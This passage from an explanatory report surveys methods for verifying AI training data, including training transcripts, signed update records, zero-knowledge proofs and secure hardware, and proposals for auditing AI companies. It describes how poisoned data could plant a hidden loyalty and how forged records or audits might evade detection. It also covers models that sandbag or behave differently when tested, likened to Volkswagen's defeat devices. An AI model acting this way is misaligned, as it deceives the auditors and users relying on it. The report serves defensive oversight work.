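Validation texts are similar texts that the Prover keeps out of training. If the model's average loss on them is 3.3 and its loss on *d* is 3.1, the score is 0.2. Before the model trains on *d*, the score should be close to zero on average, because the model hasn't trained on the validation texts either. Training on *d* adjusts the weights to predict it better, so the score jumps at the next checkpoint. It then declines as the model trains on other data and partly forgets *d*.

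Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in Pythia models with up to a billion weights. It was clearer in larger models but fainter near the end of training, when each adjustment to the weights is smaller. If a Prover invents a checkpoint instead of training on the listed data, the jump will be missing.

A Prover could also forge a transcript by choosing a convenient starting point, such as weights already close to the finished model. Or it could design or reorder examples so that genuine training on them leads to the weights it wants. To prevent both, the protocol takes the choice of initial weights and data order away from the Prover. Both depend on a random seed, a number that the Prover must calculate from the dataset:

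seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The Prover hashes every example, joins the codes together with a random number *r* it chooses, and hashes the result. Changing a single character in one example produces an unrelated seed, and so a completely different order. The checkpoints would then show memorization in the wrong places.

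This would catch the engineer in the Halden example if he trained the model on two million conversations and later deleted his 400 from the archive. The remaining conversations would produce a different seed, and the order would no longer fit the checkpoints. But an engineer who planned ahead could calculate the seed from the clean conversations and secretly add his 400 during training.

### Which forgeries the tests caught

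For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens. The run took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000, which makes 18 segments. They then simulated four kinds of false transcript:

| Forgery | What the Prover does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gluing** | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding some of the second run's data | The weights jump abnormally at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
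| **Interpolation** | Invents checkpoints in between to smooth out such a jump | The invented checkpoints show no memorization of the data listed for them |
| **Subtraction** | Lists more data than it used | Too many listed examples show no jump in memorization, even when only 5 percent are missing |
| **Addition** | Trains on extra data without listing it | The weights move unusually far, and retraining gives a different result |

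The new tests take little computation because the Verifier can run them on 1 percent of the data. They require about four loss calculations for each sampled example, and each calculation takes about a third of the computation of training on that example. The total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or about 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original training. Retraining two of the 18 segments, which this figure excludes, would add about 11 percent.

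### The problem of undeclared data

The Verifier can calculate a memorization score only for an example it has, so the score can show that the Prover didn't use a listed text but not that it used an unlisted one. In the addition experiment, Choi and colleagues enlarged one segment, either by 50 percent with the same kind of text or by 5 percent with computer code. The memorization test detected neither addition. Retraining the segment exposed both, but a Verifier has to choose the right segment to retrain.

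Suppose the Verifier retrains two of the 18 segments, chosen at random, and retraining always exposes extra data. If the Prover added data to nine segments, the chance that both retrained segments are clean is 9/18 × 8/17, or about 24 percent, so the Verifier catches the Prover about 76 percent of the time. If the extra data is in only one segment, the chance of catching it is 2/18, or about 11 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding that one segment, the Verifier would have to retrain all 18.

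The Verifier can improve these odds by choosing segments where the weights moved unusually far. A Prover can respond by replacing some of the declared data with undeclared data, so that the segment still contains the usual amount of data. The subtraction test may then detect the missing data, but only if the Prover left out enough of it.

Retraining may also fail to detect a small amount of data spread over the whole run. Halden's 400 conversations would come to about 22 per segment, among more than 100,000 others. Every segment the Verifier retrained would contain some, but their effect on the weights might be smaller than the difference the test has to allow. *OVIG* (2026), which describes a later method based on replaying training, notes that even an honest developer and honest checkers can get slightly different weights when they use different hardware.

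Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions to the training data, such as a backdoor or a single copyrighted work. It also can't detect small direct edits to the weights. These are serious gaps for an auditor looking for a secret loyalty.

Later methods replay more carefully chosen parts of training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) has the developer seal measurements from each training step, then uses them to sort training intervals into groups before sampling, so the checker can concentrate on the more suspicious ones. But the checker still replays long stretches of training, which requires substantial resources from both sides.

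### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a method that checks individual updates instead of long segments. An update is one adjustment of the weights after one batch of data, and Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 of them. Liu and Sharma designed the method mainly for machine-learning research, where readers often can't afford to repeat an experiment to check whether its authors described the training honestly.

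A checking program runs on the developer's machine alongside the training:

1. Before each update, it records a compact fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the batch, and a hash of the optimizer's state, the running totals that help determine the next adjustment.
2. After the update, it records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. It calculates a random number from what it has just recorded. In about 1 percent of cases, this number triggers a replay. The program restores the earlier state, repeats the update with the declared code and batch, and compares the results.
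4. It signs the records and links them to the previous ones, so that nobody can change or remove an entry later without breaking the chain.

The developer must commit to an update's result before learning whether the program will replay it. The replay also runs on the developer's own hardware, which avoids many of the rounding differences that a distant Verifier has to allow for.

Saving all the weights at every update would be too slow, so the program uses fingerprints instead. It multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the result. An attacker could try to change the weights in a way that leaves this result the same. Liu and Sharma prove that, if the narrow matrix has *l* columns, such a change must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in each row it affects.

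If a replay always exposes an update that used undeclared data, the chance that *k* such updates all go undetected is 0.99ᵏ. That is 99 percent for one update, 37 percent for 100 and 5 percent for 300. Suppose each batch in the Halden example contains 500 conversations, so that training takes 4,000 updates. The engineer's 400 conversations, scattered at random, would affect about 380 of them, and the program would catch him about 98 percent of the time. If he put all 400 into one update, the chance of catching him would be 1 percent, though a single update might not be enough to plant a lasting loyalty.

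The mathematical guarantee is much weaker if an attacker edits the weights so that the fingerprint stays the same. During a replay, the program compares the fingerprints and the full optimizer state, but it directly compares only one randomly chosen weight. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this by training a model with 100 million weights to behave differently on certain texts without changing its ordinary behavior or its fingerprint. The fingerprint still exposed all the modified versions they report.

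Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest setup, which used two GPUs, it made training take up to 19 percent longer and use up to 11 percent more memory. Replaying 1 percent of the updates was almost always enough to detect added, substituted or missing data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Choi and colleagues' statistical tests could not reliably detect the added data. But Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run, so these results don't show how well the method would catch an attacker who concentrated it in a few updates.

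### Asking whether a text was in the data

The record also contains a hash of every run of tokens of a certain length in each batch. Anyone with a text can hash it in the same way and look for a match. A match is evidence that the developer trained on that text. If nothing matches, the developer didn't use the text in that exact wording.

This is a membership query whose answer doesn't depend on the developer's word. An author could find out whether her book was in the data without seeing anyone else's. But like the exact matching in the copyright cases, the search would miss paraphrases and passages cut into short pieces. If the record covers only longer runs of text, an auditor also couldn't search for the name "Halden" alone.

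To link the record to a particular model, the Verifier calculates the fingerprint of the finished weights and looks for it in the record. Anyone can do this for a model whose weights are public. For a model like Claude or GPT-6, the company would have to give a Verifier access to the weights.

### Trusting the checking program

The developer being checked controls the computer that runs the checking program. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer can't alter it or forge its signatures. They call this an engineering assumption, and they describe the protection for one part of the system as best-effort. That may be enough to deter a researcher from cheating in a paper, but an AI company's chief executive who was planning to seize power could assign skilled engineers to break the program. A more secure version would use cryptography to prove that the program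 ran correctly, but it would be slower.

The record also doesn't show where the initial weights came from. A developer could start from a model that already has a secret loyalty, then fine-tune it honestly and produce a perfect record. Liu and Sharma assume that a Verifier with the initial weights would notice large amounts of hidden information in them, but the experiments with test models suggest that a loyalty would be easy to miss. To rule this out, a Verifier would need an unbroken series of records from random weights through every stage of training.

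A developer might also hide data in the training code, where the record of batches wouldn't include it. The program measures the size of the compiled code to limit this. A large dataset would be hard to hide that way, but a few short texts might fit.

### Proof without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, revealing nothing more about the model or the dataset. The developer commits to a dataset by publishing a code that ties it to that dataset, much as a hash would. If the developer proves every update, each set of weights has to follow from the previous one and the declared batch, so no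 update can use undeclared data. The Verifier doesn't need to trust a program on the developer's machine.

Cryptographic proofs of training take a long time to generate, though checking them is quick. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first such proof for deep learning. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. For language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a GPU. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and the fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. At the slowest rate the paper lists, proving 18,000 steps would occupy one GPU for about 52 days.

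Proofs are slow partly because they use a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for. They also have to cover every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report a total memory allocation of about 2.9 terabytes. This fits on one GPU only because the system works through the model layer by layer.

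Some systems save time by proving less. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to an approved dataset without proving each update. This is evidence that the model was exposed to the approved data, but it doesn't rule out that the model was also exposed to other data.

Liang and colleagues prove how a finished model performs, without involving its training data. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer then proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations takes 131 seconds. An auditor could submit two versions of some purchasing advice, one that favors Halden and one that favors a competitor, and learn which one the model gives a higher probability. The developer couldn't switch to a cleaner model after seeing the texts, but the auditor would still have to think of testing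 for Halden.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a way to make proofs practical for much larger models. The developer would train at nearly normal speed and publish hashes of intermediate results along the way. Independent devices would record the traffic between computers in the data center. An auditor would then pick random steps, and the developer would have to prove that its calculations for those steps match the hashes and the recorded traffic.

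They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs was about 500,000 times the cost of training. But their design is a blueprint, and they expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. The riskiest part is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. If that is impractical, they would have to redesign the protocol.

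### Letting the chip vouch for the training

Secure hardware has much lower overhead today. A trusted execution environment isolates a program from the rest of the computer, so even the computer's operator can't read or change what it is doing. The hardware also supports a process called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded. An outsider can then trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer.

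*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to certify which dataset a developer used for training. The system runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU and adds less than 11 percent to the running time of common operations. Large datasets don't fit in the protected memory, so the system hashes each record as the training program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. If the program can learn only from records that it reads this way, an undeclared record would change the combined hash.

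The Verifier must trust Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Excluding physical attacks is a major limitation when the developer owns the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend toward secure hardware that runs very fast but no longer resists physical attacks. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, though the next generation encrypts both.

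Many older data centers have secure processors but no secure GPUs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that the secure processor keep the model and recalculate a random sample of the GPUs' work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that countries that distrust each other may not want to depend on a few chip companies. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years.

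| Method | Largest test or target | Cost | What the Verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training transcript** | 1 billion weights for the memorization tests, 124 million for retraining | 1.3% of training, plus retraining | That the segments it doesn't retrain are clean |
| **Signed record of updates** | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time | The scrambled program and the initial weights |
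| **Zero-knowledge proof of each step** | 13 billion weights, training only a small add-on | About 1,000 times the training step | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| **Zero-knowledge proof of random steps** | 405 billion weights, on paper | 2–10% of training, estimated | The cryptography and the network monitors |
| **Secure hardware** | Language models on an H100 | Under 11% more running time | The chipmakers, and that nobody has tampered with the chips |

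### What is missing for the largest models

Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many weights as Liu and Sharma's largest model, and Meta trained it on 16,384 GPUs. When so many chips work together, the result of an addition can depend on which numbers arrive first. A replay gives exactly the same answer only if the developer controls this order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that controlling it would add 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the cost for one common way of dividing the work among chips, but another way is much harder to make repeatable. Their design also doesn't yet cover training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

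In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, the data doesn't exist before training starts, so Choi and colleagues can't calculate a seed from it. The blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

A signed record could perhaps include the answers and scores as they appear, but it would show only that the developer used those scores, not that the grader was unbiased. If Halden's engineer had altered the grader to give higher scores to answers praising Halden, the record could be complete and the model would still be loyal to Halden. The Verifier would also have to check the grader and its training.

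Companies also want to keep their data and methods secret, but Choi and colleagues' Verifier has access to the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust and letting only hashes leave it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for parties that don't trust each other, also recommends isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback.

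Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated verification in which the parties can inspect the code that handles their secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would keep the procedure private.

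Users also need to know that the model they are using is the one the Verifier checked. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, and they are becoming faster to generate. Xia and colleagues list an earlier system that takes nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. They also list a company's report that it proved the output of Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights, at 53 tokens per second on a single GPU. The proof would also have to cover the system prompt to expose changes like those xAI found in Grok's.

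Finally, these tests can confirm a developer's declaration even when the declared data contains poison. The company in the Halden example could honestly declare all two million conversations, including the engineer's 400, and pass every test. Auditors would still have to screen the declared data for poison, which is hard when the poison looks harmless.

But a proof would make the screening harder to evade. An auditor could pick random updates from the record and demand the conversations used in them, and the developer couldn't substitute others without changing the hashes. An insider could then no longer keep Halden's conversations out of the auditor's sample. If the loyalty were discovered years later, investigators could determine which updates had used the 400 conversations, provided someone had kept the text.

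## Auditing the whole company: the AI Assurance Levels

A proof of training could show which data went into one model, but not who could edit that data, whether anyone checked the edits, or what other models the company was running. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed audits that would cover all of this. They published *Frontier AI Auditing* alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage co-founded to promote outside audits of leading AI developers.

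Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he complains that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" because nobody forces them to work with outside experts. The proposal covers companies whose systems are at most a year behind the best and whose weights are private, so it mostly leaves out developers like DeepSeek.

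### Why a sound model isn't enough

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still draw wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

A company runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and tools that only its own staff use. An auditor could correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled and miss a riskier model inside the company. Engineers can also change the product after the audit by editing the system prompt, loosening a filter or connecting a new tool, all without changing the weights. For example, an audit of Grok in early May 2025 would not have covered the prompt change that made it talk about "white genocide" on 14 May.

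Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently inside software that lets it use tools and work for hours. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but neglect the security of its training systems. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and an intruder with that kind of access may also be able to tamper with training.

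Auditors would therefore look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They need to know about the hardware because a company could train or use a model without announcing it. In compute accounting, auditors compare the work the chips did with the work the company declares. If declared projects account for only 80 percent of the chips' work, the rest might have gone into a model the auditors have never seen.

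To judge how a company makes safety decisions, auditors would read meeting minutes, release checklists and incident reports, and ask staff whether the records match what happened. They would check who can approve a release and whether anyone overruled the safety team. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing as a warning. Boeing certified 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Confidential interviews might have revealed that pressure, which inspecting the parts would have missed.

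### The four levels

Each level has a higher cost than the one before and takes less on trust. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditors take on trust | Deception it should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Nearly everything the company tells them | None that is deliberate |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Several months, $1 million or more | That the parts they sample are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Favorable test results picked from a larger set, but not sustained concealment |
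| **AAL-3, high** | Several years, several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Well-studied cryptography, and that nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Determined deception by a well-funded company, including fairly small hidden training runs |

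At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of one system through an API and can switch its safety filters on and off. They see its written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and make a limited attempt to provoke bad behavior. The company provides an organization chart, some documents, interviews with key staff and written statements about how it trained the system. The auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

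AAL-2 auditors get "gray-box" access, meaning they can see part of what happens inside the model. They also receive samples of the training logs, records of the company's computing use, and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They repeat some of the company's tests to check that it ran them as described, and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They interview staff in several departments to compare written policy with practice.

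At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to every model and may examine any system or decision. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen. Automated monitoring checks for undisclosed training and changes in the models' behavior, and a certificate is no longer valid once something important changes. Someone other than the company must fund the audit, and an oversight body reads the full reports.

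At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams inspect the company's buildings at short notice and take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering. They also keep logs that nobody can alter without being detected and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Other experts try to defeat these safeguards. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to check an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

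Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer they cover, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those whose systems are closest to the best. The second group could include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the best one. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors first agreed on standard methods and ways to protect secrets. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates are uncertain and assume heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend either level for anyone, but they want the leading companies to start trying both.

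### The Volkswagen problem

The table's last column matters most if the developer is dishonest. In the podcast *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss how to make safety tests deception-proof, which they call the "Volkswagen problem".

Some of Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the emissions controls differently than in ordinary driving. Even an accurate measurement during the test therefore didn't show what the cars emitted on the road. According to BTW Media, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that affected 2.0-liter cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal use. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to obstruction of justice and to a conspiracy that involved false certification.

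An AI developer could cheat in much the same way. It could recognize the auditor's account and connect it to a better-behaved model, or tighten the filters for the week of the audit. The model itself could also cheat. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* applies the legal term for Volkswagen's software to several known problems, including sandbagging and backdoors. In each, something detects the test and secretly changes the behavior. A model with a secret loyalty would also fit this description if it held back from acting on that loyalty when someone might notice.

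AAL-1 offers almost no protection, because the company provides the connection through which the auditors test and could connect them to a different model from the one customers use. At AAL-2, auditors compare statistical signatures of the two models. This should expose a swap, but the signatures will match if the company uses a single model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. To help catch this, AAL-3 adds access to the weights and continuous monitoring of the model in ordinary use. At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company will take every opportunity to cheat.

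*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends testing environments where the company can't see the auditors' questions, and a promise from the company not to train on those questions. Otherwise, the company could train its next model to pass the tests.

Rewards for whistleblowers are one of the cheaper defenses against a fraud like Volkswagen's, because it needs engineers who know about it and could report it. Rewards would help less in the takeover that Forethought describes, where AI systems have replaced most of the staff who might report it.

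### Where a planted loyalty would show up

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Hidden loyalties don't have their own category, but Halden's engineer would come under information security, which includes sabotage and insider threats. Brundage and colleagues also say that security auditors should not overlook poisoned data.

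A hidden loyalty ordered by the chief executive is harder to classify. The category for unintended behavior covers behavior that developers and users did not intend, but the developer's leader would have intended this loyalty. Auditors who followed the list strictly might decide that checking for it was outside their job, so the list should name hidden loyalties explicitly.

Access to training data grows with each level. At AAL-1, the company only makes statements about its training. AAL-2 auditors receive subsets of the data, and AAL-3 auditors receive all of it, along with cryptographic records, which proofs of training could supply. AAL-4 adds protection against tampering with those records.

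An AAL-1 audit would almost certainly miss the 400 conversations favoring Halden. The company would describe its training in good faith, the auditors would be testing for dangerous abilities and not for bias between transformer suppliers, and Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests missed a far more alarming loyalty.

AAL-2 auditors who drew a random 1 percent of the two million conversations would get about four of Halden's, all of which look harmless. They would do better to ask who can add conversations and who reads the additions. If the answers were "anyone on the team" and "nobody", the auditors could report a serious weakness without finding the loyalty. The company could then add the missing check and review past additions. This is a strong argument for auditing the whole company, because a missing check is much easier to notice than a slight bias in purchasing advice.

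AAL-3 is the lowest level at which auditors would have a realistic chance of finding the loyalty itself, because they would have all the data and the records of who changed it. They would still have to think to look for commercial bias.

If the chief executive had planted the loyalty, AAL-3 might not be enough, because the executive could have the monitoring compromised. Only AAL-4 should withstand that. Forethought's request for auditors with full access to training data, code and logs therefore corresponds to levels that Brundage and colleagues call very difficult (AAL-3) or infeasible (AAL-4) at the time of writing.

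### What developers have given outside assessors

No developer had undergone an audit above AAL-1 when *Frontier AI Auditing* was published. Most outside assessors had the same access as an ordinary customer. A few had more access, mainly the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI.

The two government institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In some of this work they saw the models' written reasoning and internal documents. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from METR and Apollo Research, list the most that they know any of these four organizations to have received by January 2026:

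- testing through an API
- the model's written reasoning
- versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests
- a limited set of internal documents
- one interview with a member of staff
- private assurances from the company about particular facts

Training data and weights are not on the list.

Assessors seldom got access more than a few weeks before a model's launch, and some had only days. By comparison, certifying an aircraft takes months. Assessors also lost part of that time to technical problems, because developers limited how many questions they could send, updated models halfway through a test, or switched to weaker versions without notice when servers were busy. Developers also often declined to promise that they would not train on the test questions.

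METR has gone furthest toward examining companies as well as models. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging the company's work, looking at Anthropic's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. For its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also used private statements from OpenAI about the expected capabilities of its future models. In October 2026 METR reported, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that two researchers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents during three weeks of testing. OpenAI has since closed some of these gaps.

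It is harder to find out who could change what the assessors wrote. Developers and assessors usually negotiate confidential contracts, so the public rarely sees the clauses on publication. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, and the public usually can't tell whether those testers are free to discuss their work. Brundage and colleagues conclude that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information.

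In one partial solution, METR read the full version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable.

Under the proposal, a company could correct factual errors in a draft report and object to its conclusions, and the auditors would keep a record of the objections. The board would receive the full report. The company could publish its own summary, with a statement from the auditors that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. This would give the company considerable control over the wording but make it difficult to hide a serious finding.

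The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, has begun setting common rules. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers assessors' independence, their access, and disclosure of any limits on what they may publish. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one.

Participation is also voluntary, so the companies that most need an audit can avoid one. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with outside assessors regularly, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before their release.

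### Who pays, and who is qualified

Companies that hire their own auditors can reward the lenient ones with more work. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen could have lost both fees by reporting honestly.

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards from finance. An auditor's fee must not depend on the findings, lead auditors may not own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between a developer and an auditing firm must wait before working on that developer's audit. An auditing firm should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields typically limit a single client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, but so few companies build leading models that AI auditors might need a higher limit.

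Under these rules, an auditor still has an interest in winning next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues would prefer audit fees to come from insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy or the businesses that use AI. They have little evidence about which would work best, so they call for urgent research rather than recommending one. They require outside payment only at AAL-3, so a developer could still pay its own auditor at the two levels they recommend now.

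Even an assessor who takes no money from developers depends on them for access to the next model. Changing who pays assessors won't end this dependence unless someone other than the developer also decides who gets access.

AVERI has its own ties to the industry. It had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million by its launch, according to Kahn. The donors include a company that insures AI risks, which would benefit from audits, and current and former employees of AI developers. Brundage reports that no donor provides most of the money, and that five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered free use of their models. AVERI describes itself as a think tank and plans only a few pilot audits, so it has less to gain from pleasing developers than a commercial auditor would. But some of the people who wrote its proposal work for organizations that could be paid to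 do audits. Their experience makes their account of current practice more credible, but their employers' financial interest is a reason for more caution about their estimates of how much auditing the world needs.

Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than money. An AAL-3 audit at $5 million a year would cost Anthropic about 0.3 percent of what it paid to settle the lawsuit over pirated books. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of leading models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK institute more than 100 technical staff. Developers can pay experts far more than auditors can, and many experts already own shares in the companies they would audit.

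Kahn reports that Brundage's answer is to build "dream teams" from accounting firms, companies that test computer security, AI safety nonprofits and universities. The written proposal also includes training academics for part-time audit work and letting people who recently left a developer do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

This could probably supply enough people for AAL-1 and AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues admit that auditors could not meet the demand if every leading developer asked for the highest levels at once. The shortage is therefore worst at the levels where auditors would have a good chance of finding a planted loyalty.

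### Leaks and false reassurance

The deeper an audit goes, the more an auditor could leak. Model weights, unreleased research and details of security systems are valuable to competitors and hostile states, and one auditing firm may work for several competing developers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors work in the company's offices or on its laptops, sign confidentiality agreements, and divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Lawyers and accountants already use similar arrangements when one company considers buying another. The newspapers' experts searched OpenAI's training data in a single room on OpenAI's laptops, which suggests that outsiders can examine large datasets without taking copies away. Secure chips could let auditors run tests without seeing the weights, but trials have so far used only small models that are not commercial products.

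Dividing the material among auditors makes a loyalty harder to find. If one reads the change records and another reads the conversations, neither may connect the engineer with Halden. A lead auditor who can see everything would reduce this problem, but would also be an obvious target for spies.

An audit can also do harm by making people trust a company that doesn't deserve it. Financial auditors promise only reasonable confidence that the accounts are right, but much of the public believes they guarantee that there is no fraud. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. A well-known example is the German payments company Wirecard, whose auditors failed to detect fraud.

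AI auditors also have less reliable tools than accountants. A researcher writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was unsure whether the techniques available at the time would be enough to reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year later. A model with a planted loyalty might be harder still to catch, because someone designed it to avoid detection.

The levels are partly a response to this problem. Each report would have to state its level, what the auditors could not examine, and when its conclusions stop being valid. A careful buyer could then see that an AAL-1 audit doesn't rule out deliberate concealment. Others may notice only the word "audited", and developers would have little reason to explain the audit's limits in their marketing.

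Auditors may also end up merely checking boxes, as inspectors have repeatedly found in finance. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one the United States created after Enron's collapse. The body could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access to see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Until governments give such a body the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, customers, insurers and investors will have to press auditors to do good work.

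## Legal duties to be audited, and how one worked in New York City

Governments have begun to require audits of AI, and New York City has the longest record to judge. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias every year. Few employers have published an audit, and the city has rarely noticed when one is missing. Most of the newer laws for developers of the largest models don't require an outside audit, though Illinois will require one from 2028.

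### What the hiring audits measure

New York City's law covers software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains, an employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have received notice. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but one of them chooses and pays the auditor.

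For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

If the tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

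### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, searching as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

That is fewer than 5 percent, but the other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgment. An employer whose recruiters also read résumés can decide that its tool is exempt without telling anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also attributes the law's limited effect to employers' discretion.

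Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers that got bad results may have kept the audits private by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't apply.

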